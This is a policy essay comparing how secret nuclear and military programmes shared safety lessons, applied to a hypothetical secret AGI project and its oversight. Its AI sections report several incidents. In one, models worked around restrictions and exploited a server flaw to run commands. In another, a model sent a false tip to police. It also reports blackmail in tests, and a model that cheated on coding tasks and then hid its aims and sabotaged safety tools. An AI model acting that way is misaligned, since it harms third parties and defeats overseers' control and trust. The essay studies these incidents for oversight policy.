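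James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in April 2019 and sued that July. In February 2020, Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month (Lawfare, 2020). By Bryant's account in The Day's *Federal judge rules that Navy must release documents*, the judge said that he normally deferred to the government in such cases but that it was being overly cautious here.

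The U.S. Navy released the first batch of records on the loss of the submarine USS Thresher on 23 September 2020, 57 years after the sinking, according to its *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020). It still withheld information about platforms, weapons and systems that it thought needed protection.

Some of the released material is very detailed. In testimony that the U.S. Navy released, a witness discusses whether anyone had fitted locally made strainers in the high-pressure air system. Strainers mattered because ice could block the air there, among other places. This detail could help someone like Bryant, who doubts the Navy's explanation and had no good way to check it, and it is hard to see how it could have helped an enemy in 2019.

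The delay probably did little harm to submariners, because the Navy had applied the lessons within months. It mainly made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the lessons were right. The Soviet Union's handling of reactor faults had much worse consequences, because reactor operators were among those who weren't told about them.

### What silence cost at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, which slowed the reaction. To shut the reactor down, operators lowered control rods into it. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a section of graphite.

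When operators raised a control rod all the way, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core with water underneath. If they then lowered it, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up until the absorbing section arrived. The effect was small for a few rods, but if nearly all of them were out, the emergency shutdown could cause a surge of power. The surge would boil more water, and since steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power would rise further.

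The Soviet authorities had evidence of both problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 report on the accident, INSAG-7, describes two earlier warnings:

- In 1975 an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad damaged fuel and showed how hard the reactor could be to control. It led to only limited changes, and the staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused it.
- In 1983 tests at a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, revealed that lowering the rods could raise the power. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to restrict how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He never imposed the restriction, and people apparently forgot about it.

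So a warning was given, but it never became an instruction that an operator would see. Operators had a rule to keep a minimum number of rods in the core. According to INSAG-7, they thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and didn't know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. On the night of the accident they had withdrawn almost all the rods. When they pressed the emergency button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

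A warning might not have prevented the accident. The test that night was badly planned, the operators departed from the plan, and INSAG-7 blames a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. But the Soviet Union made its other RBMKs safer afterward by changing the control rods and requiring operators to keep more of them in the core. It could have imposed that requirement in 1983 at little cost.

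The most useful warning, that shutting down the reactor can raise its power if nearly all the control rods are out, would have taken one short sentence. It states the general cause and implies an operating limit. A foreign government would have learned almost nothing from it about making plutonium, which was the purpose of the military reactors the RBMK was developed from.

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet officials told experts in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's first report largely accepted this. INSAG-7 corrected the account six years later, but until then foreign engineers had a misleading explanation of the worst accident in their field.

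Warnings could also go unsent for reasons other than secrecy. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. The company still hadn't done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with another of its reactors. An AGI project would need to make someone responsible for sending each warning once officials had agreed that it wasn't secret.

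### The Goldsboro bomb

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As they fell, one of them went through most of the steps it would have in a deliberate drop. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding.

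Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, described the accident this way in a secret 1969 memo. He concluded that this type of bomb had not been safe enough to carry on routine airborne patrols. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and *The Guardian* published it in September 2013, 52 years after the accident.

The general cause had been in print since 1962, when the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed. Jones, the government's own engineer, wrote his memo partly to correct Lapp's account, but readers could not see what he thought until 2013. Before then, they had to choose between Lapp's alarming version and the government's reassurances.

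The security case for keeping the memo secret was weak by the time it was released. Details of how a bomb arms itself might help someone who had stolen one, but the military had retired this type in 1966, three years before Jones wrote the memo. Officials may have kept it secret partly out of embarrassment, or perhaps nobody had a reason to review an old document until Schlosser asked for it.

Weapons engineers learned from accidents like this one. In the 1970s they developed devices that block electricity from the detonators unless a distinctive signal arrives, and others that fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb. As with Thresher, insiders could act on the lesson, but the public couldn't check whether they had done enough.

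### Accident details shared between rivals

The best counterexample to this secrecy is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (LA-13638), which Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2000. A criticality accident happens when people accidentally bring together enough uranium or plutonium, in the right arrangement, to start a chain reaction. Three of the report's six authors were Russian. Around the same time, the US and Russian governments were also holding exchanges on the safety of nuclear warheads.

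The report covers 60 accidents, 22 of them in plants that processed nuclear material. Thirteen of those 22 happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Earlier American editions had included none of the Soviet or Russian plant accidents. By adding them, the Russian authors more than doubled the evidence that safety engineers had about processing plants.

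The report gives technical details, including the sizes of vessels, the amounts of material and the order of events. For example, it describes an accident in December 1968 at the Soviet plant at Mayak, where workers were pouring a plutonium solution into a 60-litre container whose shape allowed a chain reaction. One started, and everyone left the building. The shift supervisor then deceived the radiation officer who was trying to keep him out, went back in and handled the container. This set off another burst of radiation, which killed him.

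Each level of detail in this account is useful to a plant manager. The management lesson is that a supervisor shouldn't be able to overrule the person guarding the door. The general cause was an improvised container of the wrong shape, and the technical detail shows how little solution it took to cause the accident. All but one of the 22 plant accidents involved liquids, and knowing this is far more useful than knowing that "mishandling" causes accidents.

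Russia gave up little by sharing this, because 12 of its 13 cases happened between 1953 and 1978, the United States already had plenty of bombs, and the basic physics was well known. LA-13638 is therefore good evidence that rivals can share technical detail once it no longer gives anyone an advantage, but weak evidence that they would do so in the middle of a race. A warning about AI that arrived 20 years late would be almost useless.

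### An AI incident report in three layers

AI companies have been publishing incident reports much faster than that. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing while it was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

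The table sorts the report's lessons into layers and adds details from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

| Layer | What Anthropic disclosed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Management practice | It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems | Any developer that tests AI agents |
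| General cause | Most cases were forms of "persistence": when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping | Any developer, and customers deciding what to let an agent do |
| Technical detail | One model found a script on a university's server that would return any file, read the script's own code, found a flaw in it and used the flaw to run commands | Security staff, and attackers if they could identify the server |

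Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case because the organisations had asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A state project would have the same reason to protect the victims of an incident through secrecy. Anthropic also briefed the White House and told each agency involved, so the people who most needed the missing details could get them. Some of the names have come out anyway. Philadelphia's police identified themselves, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that 20 visa applications were also filed through a State Department website during the tests.

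The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and, by most accounts, the police heard about it on 7 October. A rule requiring an AGI project to publish safety findings within 30 days would not have shortened the first 72 days of that delay, because there was no finding yet.

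Outsiders can help a developer discover its own accidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models had done the same. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the search found three incidents but missed a fourth, which staff found while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A secret project might have neither a competitor's disclosure nor an outside evaluator to prompt such searches.

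In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also published an account of its own incident, which happened during a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did in such tests, and has since stopped doing so. This is an encouraging precedent because the institute disclosed that one of its own practices had gone wrong. But it was testing another organisation's model, so it had no training secrets to protect.

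### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with Thresher works well for faults in a model's surroundings. A test environment wrongly connected to the internet is a lot like a badly brazed joint. A project could publish the cause, the fix and a checklist for inspectors, and rivals would learn very little about the model. It could also copy SUBSAFE quite closely by refusing to run a powerful model until independent staff had seen evidence that the environment was sealed, and by letting any of them stop the run.

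Releasing safety findings while withholding capabilities works badly for faults in the model itself, because a model's dangerous behaviors and its useful abilities may come from the same training. By contrast, the Navy can explain a leak in a submarine's pipes without describing its torpedoes, because the two systems are almost entirely separate.

Persistence is a good example. Developers want agents that keep going when a task is hard, and they train models partly by rewarding them for finishing. This probably also teaches models to get around obstacles they should respect, though calling the habit "persistence" doesn't establish its cause. If so, a full technical account of the habit would have to explain how the developer rewards its models for completing long tasks, which would be very valuable information for competitors.

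Such an account would give away less if other developers widely shared the cause. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had threatened blackmail in tests and concluded that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Every developer trains on internet text, so publishing this finding gave away little.

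A November 2025 paper, described in IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, is a more revealing case. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on them, then began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. Anthropic traced this behaviour to the cheating and found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. Other developers can use this finding to make their models safer, but also to keep training on flawed tasks that they might otherwise have had to discard, which is a modest capability gain.

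Anthropic published this anyway, which shows that a developer can disclose what in training caused a serious failure even during a race. A secret project would find this harder, since its training methods would presumably be a large part of its lead. It could try to write a warning like the one Chernobyl's operators needed, such as "if you reward a model for passing coding tests it can cheat on, check whether it has started to hide its aims". That would give other developers something to check without revealing the project's own methods. For some faults, though, this won't be possible, because any warning will make sense only to someone who knows how the project trained its model.

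## Cleared outside scientists as intermediaries

When a warning makes sense only to people who know how a secret project trained its model, the government can show the evidence to a few trusted outsiders and let them share their conclusions publicly. The United States has used scientists this way since about 1960, mainly through JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on technical problems, many of them classified.

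### How JASON works

JASON's members choose its new members. Members keep their university jobs and do much of their work together over a few weeks each summer near San Diego. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) describes them as often anonymous. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a May 2026 Pentagon notice, puts membership at about 70 and requires at least four meetings a year. Some work requires Top Secret clearances and access to the most restricted programmes, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

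A JASON study begins when a government agency, the sponsor, agrees to pay for answers to a set of questions. The agency's scientists brief JASON's members, who question them and write a report. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, handles the money, travel and security, and delivers the report to the sponsor. The sponsor decides who may read it. If the report is secret, JASON often writes an unclassified summary, which the sponsor also controls.

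### How long plutonium cores last

JASON's best-known review concerned the plutonium core, or "pit", of a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that conventional explosives compress the pit to start a chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, this first explosion sets off a second, much larger one, which fails completely if the first is too weak. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so designers worried that old pits would stop working.

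In the mid-2000s Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the weapons, were estimating how long pits would last. Congress required JASON to review their work (Lewis 2006). The NNSA, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, set JASON six questions, including whether plutonium the laboratories had aged artificially was a good stand-in for old plutonium and whether each estimated lifetime was valid. JASON heard briefings between July 2004 and June 2006.

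For each weapon, the laboratories compared a margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. M is how far the first explosion is expected to exceed the minimum needed to set off the second. As a pit ages, M falls and U grows, and the pit's lifetime ends when M equals U.

The answer can depend heavily on how analysts combine uncertainties. Take an invented weapon with a margin of 5 and an uncertainty of 4, in arbitrary units. Its margin falls by 0.01 a year, and that rate is itself uncertain by 0.01 a year:

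- If analysts simply add the two uncertainties, the lifetime is the T at which 5 − 0.01T = 4 + 0.01T, which is 50 years.
- If they treat the uncertainties as independent and combine their squares, it is the T at which 5 − 0.01T = √(4² + (0.01T)²), which is 90 years.

JASON pointed out this problem for weapons with small margins. Only a reviewer who could see the real margins would know which weapons it affected.

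The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. JASON went further in *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the unclassified version of its report. It judged that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that there were clear ways to deal with the rest. Old underground tests gave no sign of harmful ageing within a century, and damaged plutonium partly repairs itself.

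They were less satisfied with the evidence on plutonium's strength, because researchers had measured it under much gentler conditions than those in an exploding weapon. Their most urgent recommendation was to re-examine several weapons within weeks, and the laboratories had largely done so by the time the public version came out.

That version names all 13 authors and explains much of their reasoning, so a physicist without a clearance could check, for example, the argument that plutonium is unlikely to swell. But the summary leaves out the margins and doesn't identify the weapons with shorter lifetimes, so outsiders can't check the verdict on any particular weapon. Even so, an American Physical Society newsletter reported in 2007 that the summary had cast doubt on the need for a proposed replacement warhead, which Congress later stopped funding.

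### The Drell panel

Congress can also appoint its own cleared scientists. In the spring of 1990 the public learned that the weapons laboratories wanted the SRAM-A nuclear missile removed from bombers waiting on runways, where a fire might scatter its plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. People had raised concerns about the missile since 1974. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, for an independent review. Drell later worked on the 2006 pit study, and Foster was a former director of Livermore.

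Their report, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), kept its section on individual weapons secret, but the public part was still very critical. Only about half of the weapons had modern electrical safety systems, and a quarter had explosives that were hard to set off by accident. Better computer models had shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than officials had believed. The panel was concerned that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended.

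It also recommended changes to the way the government dealt with safety concerns:

- A "red team" would look for dangers in each weapon. None of its members could belong to the team developing that weapon, and it could take disputes as high as the secretaries of defense and energy.
- A small committee of experienced outsiders would report directly to both secretaries and help brief Congress every year.
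- In any dispute, the people responsible for a weapon would have to prove it safe. A lack of evidence that it was unsafe would not be enough.

The defense secretary took SRAM-A off alert in June 1990, six months before the report appeared, so the panel doesn't deserve credit for that. The government adopted some of its proposals on handling weapons and later set up a joint advisory committee. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for an activist group, Mello (1995) argues that retiring old weapons after the Cold War removed most of the other problems. Officials refused a redesign of the newest submarine warhead that would have cost more than $3 billion, and according to Mello, Drell himself came to think such changes weren't worth making.

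Experts with access also disagreed. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress consulted separately, saw much less need for completely new designs than the panel did. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel attributes the difference mainly to politics, because new designs would require nuclear tests and Kidder wanted a test ban. Von Hippel also noticed that the panel's public report hinted that some warheads failed a basic safety standard, while Kidder's indicated that these were artillery shells. A careful reader could learn more from the two unclassified reports together than from either alone.

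### JASON's contract since 2019

JASON's position is less secure than its long history suggests. On 28 March 2019, two days before its contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for the next one. It offered to pay for a single study, without the arrangement that let other agencies commission work from JASON. The Pentagon's research office refused to discuss the decision with the Federation of American Scientists.

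The NNSA then kept the group operating with a $5 million contract for three studies, which it extended in January 2020, Defense Daily reported. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the Pentagon's decision, and in December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). In 2021 the Pentagon gave MITRE a new contract worth up to $47 million.

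While JASON depended on the NNSA for its survival, it wrote a short letter urging the government to restart plutonium pit production "as expeditiously as possible" (quoted in Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*). The NNSA used the letter to help justify the new pit factories it wanted to build. Nothing public suggests that JASON changed its advice to please the agency, but an advisory group shouldn't depend for its survival on the agency it is judging.

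Congress ordered a fuller study of pits, which JASON finished in March 2026. On 15 July, the NNSA released the first public copy of the unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), with almost all of the text blacked out. The agency cited an exemption for internal advice, not one for secret information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* points out that the public could read summaries of both earlier studies.

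*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA released the text on 7 August but is still withholding the full report. JASON found that the changes in plutonium so far didn't call the weapons' present performance into question. That weakens the case for hurrying to build new factories, though JASON also recommended being able to make pits in case problems appear later.

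JASON still seems to be working. HigherGov (2026) lists a Pentagon order worth up to $7 million that supports the group until the end of February 2027. The main contract stopped accepting new orders in August 2026, and no successor appears to be public. But *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of other outside experts since President Trump took office.

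### What JASON concluded about AI

In January 2017 JASON published a report for the Pentagon on AI and AGI. The group was impressed by deep learning but warned that such systems were hard to verify, explain and make reliable, and it urged the Pentagon to support research on these problems. That advice holds up well. JASON also dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI, saying that most computer scientists considered them uninformed at best.

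Many experts would have agreed with the judgment in 2017, but it now looks wrong. Access to secrets wouldn't have helped, since the important research was public. JASON's members were distinguished scientists, but few specialised in AI. A group judging an AGI project would need people who had trained and tested large models themselves, and many of those people would have worked for the companies its advice would affect.

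### What access adds, and what it can't replace

Cleared advisers can give a second opinion based on evidence that other outsiders can't see. Suppose the project finds that a common training step makes models hide their aims, but only in training runs larger than any company has announced. Companies might test their smaller models, find nothing and ignore the warning. The advisers could say they had examined the evidence and found the danger real, without revealing the size of the runs.

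But the project could limit what the advisers consider. The NNSA asked JASON whether the laboratories' estimates were sound, not whether the country needed a new pit factory. An AGI project could likewise ask whether its staff had run a test properly without asking whether they should be using the model. JASON's defenders can reply that narrow questions keep scientists to what they know, that members can turn down a study, and that the group has given its sponsors unwelcome answers. These are good replies when the sponsor asks a reasonable question, but they don't address the case where the sponsor never asks it.

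Control over release is a bigger problem. The NNSA relented within about three weeks in 2026, but only because outsiders knew Congress had ordered the study and could ask for the summary. Nobody would know to ask for a report on a project whose existence was secret.

Advisers also can't show the public most of their evidence. The usual defence is that without them the public would have only the project's own verdict, which it can't check either, and that respected scientists have reputations to lose. Another defence is that other developers might soon build similar models. If advisers warned of a fault and it appeared in public models a year later, people would have good reason to trust their next warning. Reassurances would be harder to test, because a fault can stay hidden for a long time.

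The number of outside scientists also matters. Thirteen people wrote the pit report, while Kokotajlo wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to a company's internal models. A small group is much better suited to checking a mature science like plutonium ageing than to finding unknown faults in a new kind of AI. Still, the Drell panel could be useful with only three members because engineers inside the laboratories had already found many of the problems. Advisers to an AGI project might do the most good by asking its staff what worries them and making sure senior officials hear the answers.

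### A cleared group for an AGI project

The group's size should depend on its workload. If it carried out 12 major reviews a year, and each took five advisers four weeks, it would need 240 adviser-weeks a year. Thirty advisers could do that if each gave eight weeks. They would need help from full-time engineers, because professors who visit for a few weeks can't keep up with a project that changes its models every month.

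Such engineers could come from the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as outside assessors of AI models. It names those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers. The assessments would work as they do for cloud services, which outside assessors check before government agencies authorise them.

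The Defense Department sponsors several of these centres. If it also ran the AGI project, the cleared scientists might be better based at the National AI Laboratory that the Federation proposes in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. This would be a new research centre for the Commerce Department, with more freedom than an ordinary government office to compete with companies for staff.

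The advisers would need to run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between checking how a developer did its assessment and applying independent methods. JASON's pit review was mostly the former. That wouldn't be enough for a model that can recognise its developer's tests. The advisers and their engineers should be able to:

- use the strongest model, with its safeguards switched off, inside the project's secure buildings;
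- examine its internal activity and training records;
- interview any member of staff without a manager present;
- choose some of their own questions.

The outside scientists wouldn't need to take the model's weights away. Even so, each extra person with this much access could leak information, which is a good reason to prefer 30 advisers to several hundred.

Congress should fund the group for several years at a time and receive its reports directly, so that no single office could end it as the Pentagon nearly ended JASON. Members could choose their successors, as JASON's do, but they shouldn't hold shares in AI companies. *Lawsuit says Pentagon’s future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) describes a current dispute over membership, in which three watchdog groups are suing over a panel and arguing that the defence executives on it shouldn't be shaping military priorities.

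The group should use the Drell panel's burden of proof and ask whether the project has shown that a model is safe enough for its present use. It could publish its answer every three months, along with the number of members who disagreed. Publishing on fixed dates would avoid revealing when the project had finished a new model.

Any member who disagreed should have the right to publish a short dissent. Officials could remove specific secret facts if they gave Congress written reasons, but they couldn't remove the conclusion or delay publication by more than, say, 14 days. A dissent such as "the project's tests can't rule out hidden aims" would reveal very little about how the model works. Readers couldn't tell whether the majority or the dissenter was right, but Congress would know whom to question in a closed hearing.

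## Prepublication review and inconvenient findings

Cleared advisers could publish a dissent if Congress gave them that right. But the project's own scientists would have to go through prepublication review, which requires people who have had access to secrets to submit their writing to the government before publishing it. Such rules already cover millions of intelligence staff and military personnel, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, the Knight Institute's page about its lawsuit against the rules. In an AGI project, they would cover the people most likely to know that a safety method didn't work.

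### Who must submit what

Judge Niemeyer (2021), writing for a federal appeals court in *Edgar v. Haines*, summarised the rules of four agencies. The table gives the rules as they stood then.

| Agency | What authors must submit | What reviewers may cut | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence, on subjects where the author had access to secrets | Classified information | 30 days, longer for long or complex works |
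| Defense Department | Official information about military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" | Classified, export-controlled and other protected information, including harmless facts that together could reveal a secret | 10 working days for articles, 30 for books |
| NSA | Anything the author isn't sure is unclassified and approved for release | Classified or unapproved information | 25 days |
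| ODNI | Anything about the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | Sensitive intelligence information | 30 days, if priorities allow |

The duty to submit writing for review continues after people leave, and some of the agreements they sign even cover fiction. Each agency can send a manuscript to other agencies that have an interest in it. An author who objects to a cut appeals first to the agency that made it.

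If the Defense Department ran the AGI project, a former engineer would have to submit almost anything she wrote about her old field for review, because almost any safety result would relate to information the department held. The NSA's reported idea of giving clearances to cryptographers at AI companies could bring some of them under similar rules.

### The law since 1980

The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review, as he had promised to do when he joined. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no secrets. The Court still gave the government all his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority reasoned that an officer who relies on his own judgment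 may reveal something whose importance only the agency understands. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources stopped cooperating after this book and others like it.

Justice Stevens, one of three dissenters, pointed out that the CIA would have had to clear the book without changes. He warned that reviewers could delay a critical work, or persuade its author to change more than secrecy required. The majority answered that if an author and the agency couldn't agree, the agency would have to ask a court to block publication.

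The Justice Department later advised another agency that courts probably wouldn't let it restrain personal opinions that weren't based on classified information. That advice offers little comfort to a scientist whose opinions come from working inside a secret project, though it offers some to an ordinary civil servant.

In 2019 five former officials challenged the whole system. Four of them described their dealings with reviewers:

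- Melvin Goodman said the CIA took 11 months over his book *Whistleblower at the CIA*, when it had typically taken less than two over his manuscripts. He believed that every change it demanded was meant to spare the agency embarrassment.
- Mark Fallon waited about seven months for the Defense Department. He said some of its cuts covered material already in unclassified congressional reports.
- Richard Immerman waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA. He appealed, and then published roughly 80% of what reviewers had first removed.
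- Timothy Edgar accepted cuts he thought unjustified because he didn't want to delay his book or spoil his relationship with the reviewers.

Immerman's allegation is the most telling of these because the agencies backed down. But the judges dismissed the case before trial, so no court tested any of the allegations. Five plaintiffs also can't show how reviewers treat most authors.

The appeals court agreed that the rules could deter a reasonable person from writing, which was enough to let the plaintiffs sue. It then upheld the rules, noting that the plaintiffs had freely signed their agreements, and rejected four specific complaints:

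1. Authors have to submit a lot because the aim is to catch accidental disclosures, and reviewers can cut only a small part of what they read.
2. The rules can cover people who never held a clearance, because they may also have come across secrets.
3. The standards for cuts are clear enough because they are tied to classified or otherwise protected information. Reviewers may even cut facts that are already public, because a former official who repeats them appears to confirm them.
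4. The agencies have target deadlines, and a few slow reviews of books don't make the whole system unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022. Federal News Network reports that authors can still sue over particular cuts. It quotes a lawyer who complains that reviewers have a strong incentive to cut too much and no incentive to stop.

The point about confirming public facts matters most for safety findings. Suppose outside researchers suspect that a common training technique makes models hide their aims. If a project scientist publicly said the same thing, they could be nearly certain. This confirmation would make her statement useful, but it would also give reviewers a lawful reason to cut it.

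### James Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997. In his spare time he wrote an article arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons, which was President Obama's stated goal but an awkward one for a laboratory that designs them. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) and the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014) give this account of what followed:

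1. The laboratory's rules didn't require Doyle to submit private work, but he did so anyway. A reviewer cleared the article on 29 January 2013, and the journal *Survival* put it online a few days later.
2. Within a week, a scientist in the weapons directorate and someone on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee had raised concerns that it contained secrets.
3. On 7 February three trained reviewers told the laboratory's chief classification officer that they saw none. He overruled them.
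4. The laboratory searched Doyle's home computer for drafts, which he at first resisted. It also put him on unpaid leave for a day, suspended his nuclear clearance for a month and withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.
5. Classification officials at the Energy and State departments agreed that the article contained classified information. In June 2014 the Energy Department rejected his complaint of retaliation.
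6. On 8 July 2014, a day after reporters asked the department about the dispute, the laboratory told him he had lost his job.

The Center for Public Integrity concluded that the secret was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Almost nobody doubts the arsenal exists, but American officials aren't supposed to confirm it.

The laboratory said it had laid Doyle off for budget reasons. Scott Gibbs, a manager above him, said the complaints he heard were about secrets, not Doyle's opinions, and that people routinely lose access they don't need for their current work. A former supervisor who respected Doyle said it had been hard to find funding for his expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group that had worked with Doyle, says in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* that the laboratory laid off only 14 of its more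 than 10,000 employees that year. That rate, about one in 700, makes coincidence look unlikely, though less so for someone whose work was hard to fund.

An internal review in 2013 found that Doyle had followed the rules, that the people who thought his article contained secrets had acted in good faith, and that the laboratory's policies were unclear. It also found no infringement of intellectual freedom but didn't explain how it reached that conclusion.

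The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) doesn't name Doyle but describes an article with the same history. Inspectors found that the classification officer had failed to pass on new guidance properly, so two analysts in turn had cleared the article without it. The inspectors treated those clearances as the mistake. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrets got loose at nuclear weapons laboratory, an auditor says*, a spokeswoman said the inspectors hadn't tried to find out whether the laboratory classified too much. The classification officer called the inspectors' report technically inaccurate.

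The department's nuclear security chief had also asked for an investigation into whether Doyle had lost his job because of the article. In *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the energy secretary, Doyle (2015) complained that almost a year later nobody had carried it out. By then he had filed a second complaint, about his dismissal. Jacobson (2015) reported in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* that the department had accepted the complaint and mediation had begun. In August 2015, however, the laboratory's contractor asked the department to dismiss the complaint.

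Both sides may be partly right. The rule about Israel was real and Doyle may well have broken it, but perhaps nobody would have looked so closely if he had written in favour of nuclear weapons.

### How NASA played down climate science

Officials can also bury a finding without using secrecy law. In December 2005, NASA's press office refused to let James Hansen, an agency climate scientist, give an interview to National Public Radio. Fourteen senators later asked for an investigation, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) reports the results.

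Investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and concluded that from late 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in news releases and in its handling of interviews. The refusal to let Hansen speak was partly due to concern that he would discuss policy. Political appointees in the office said that many draft releases were badly written or too technical, but investigators found the scientists more persuasive. They found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had ordered this. ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion* quotes their finding that some scientists said they had censored themselves and others "simply gave up".

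NASA's press office controlled only one of several channels for releasing findings. The agency's scientists continued to publish in journals and speak at conferences, and in a separate audit none of 287 authors at four NASA centres reported any suppression of their work. Hansen's colleagues could also show journalists the original science beside the altered press release, which Doyle couldn't lawfully have done with secret material.

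In June 2026, officials reportedly told NIST's testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models. This looks more like Hansen's case than Doyle's, since the officials seem to have stopped publication without first classifying each report. The pause may have been more effective, because the centre's staff couldn't simply send their assessments of unreleased models to a journal.

### Why outsiders can't tell

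Prepublication review is meant to stop the release of real secrets, such as how to build a detonator. Officials misuse it when they block a true claim because it embarrasses them, which the 2009 classification order forbids. An outsider sees the same blacked-out paragraph in both cases, and the author can't explain what was in it. Doyle wouldn't even tell reporters the name of his own article.

In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Sen. Markey to DoE*, Senator Edward Markey wrote that the Department of Energy's procedures were at best too vague to apply uniformly and at worst a means of silencing dissent. Even as a senator, and with the article available online, he could not tell which description was correct.

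Inconsistent decisions are the best clue outsiders have that a reviewer is applying a rule selectively. Doyle claims in his letter that two months after classifying his article, the same officer cleared a laboratory publication containing the same information. If so, the officer was applying the rule selectively. But an agency can always reply that the second clearance was the mistake, much as the inspectors did about the clearances of Doyle's own article.

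### A researcher who finds that the main method fails

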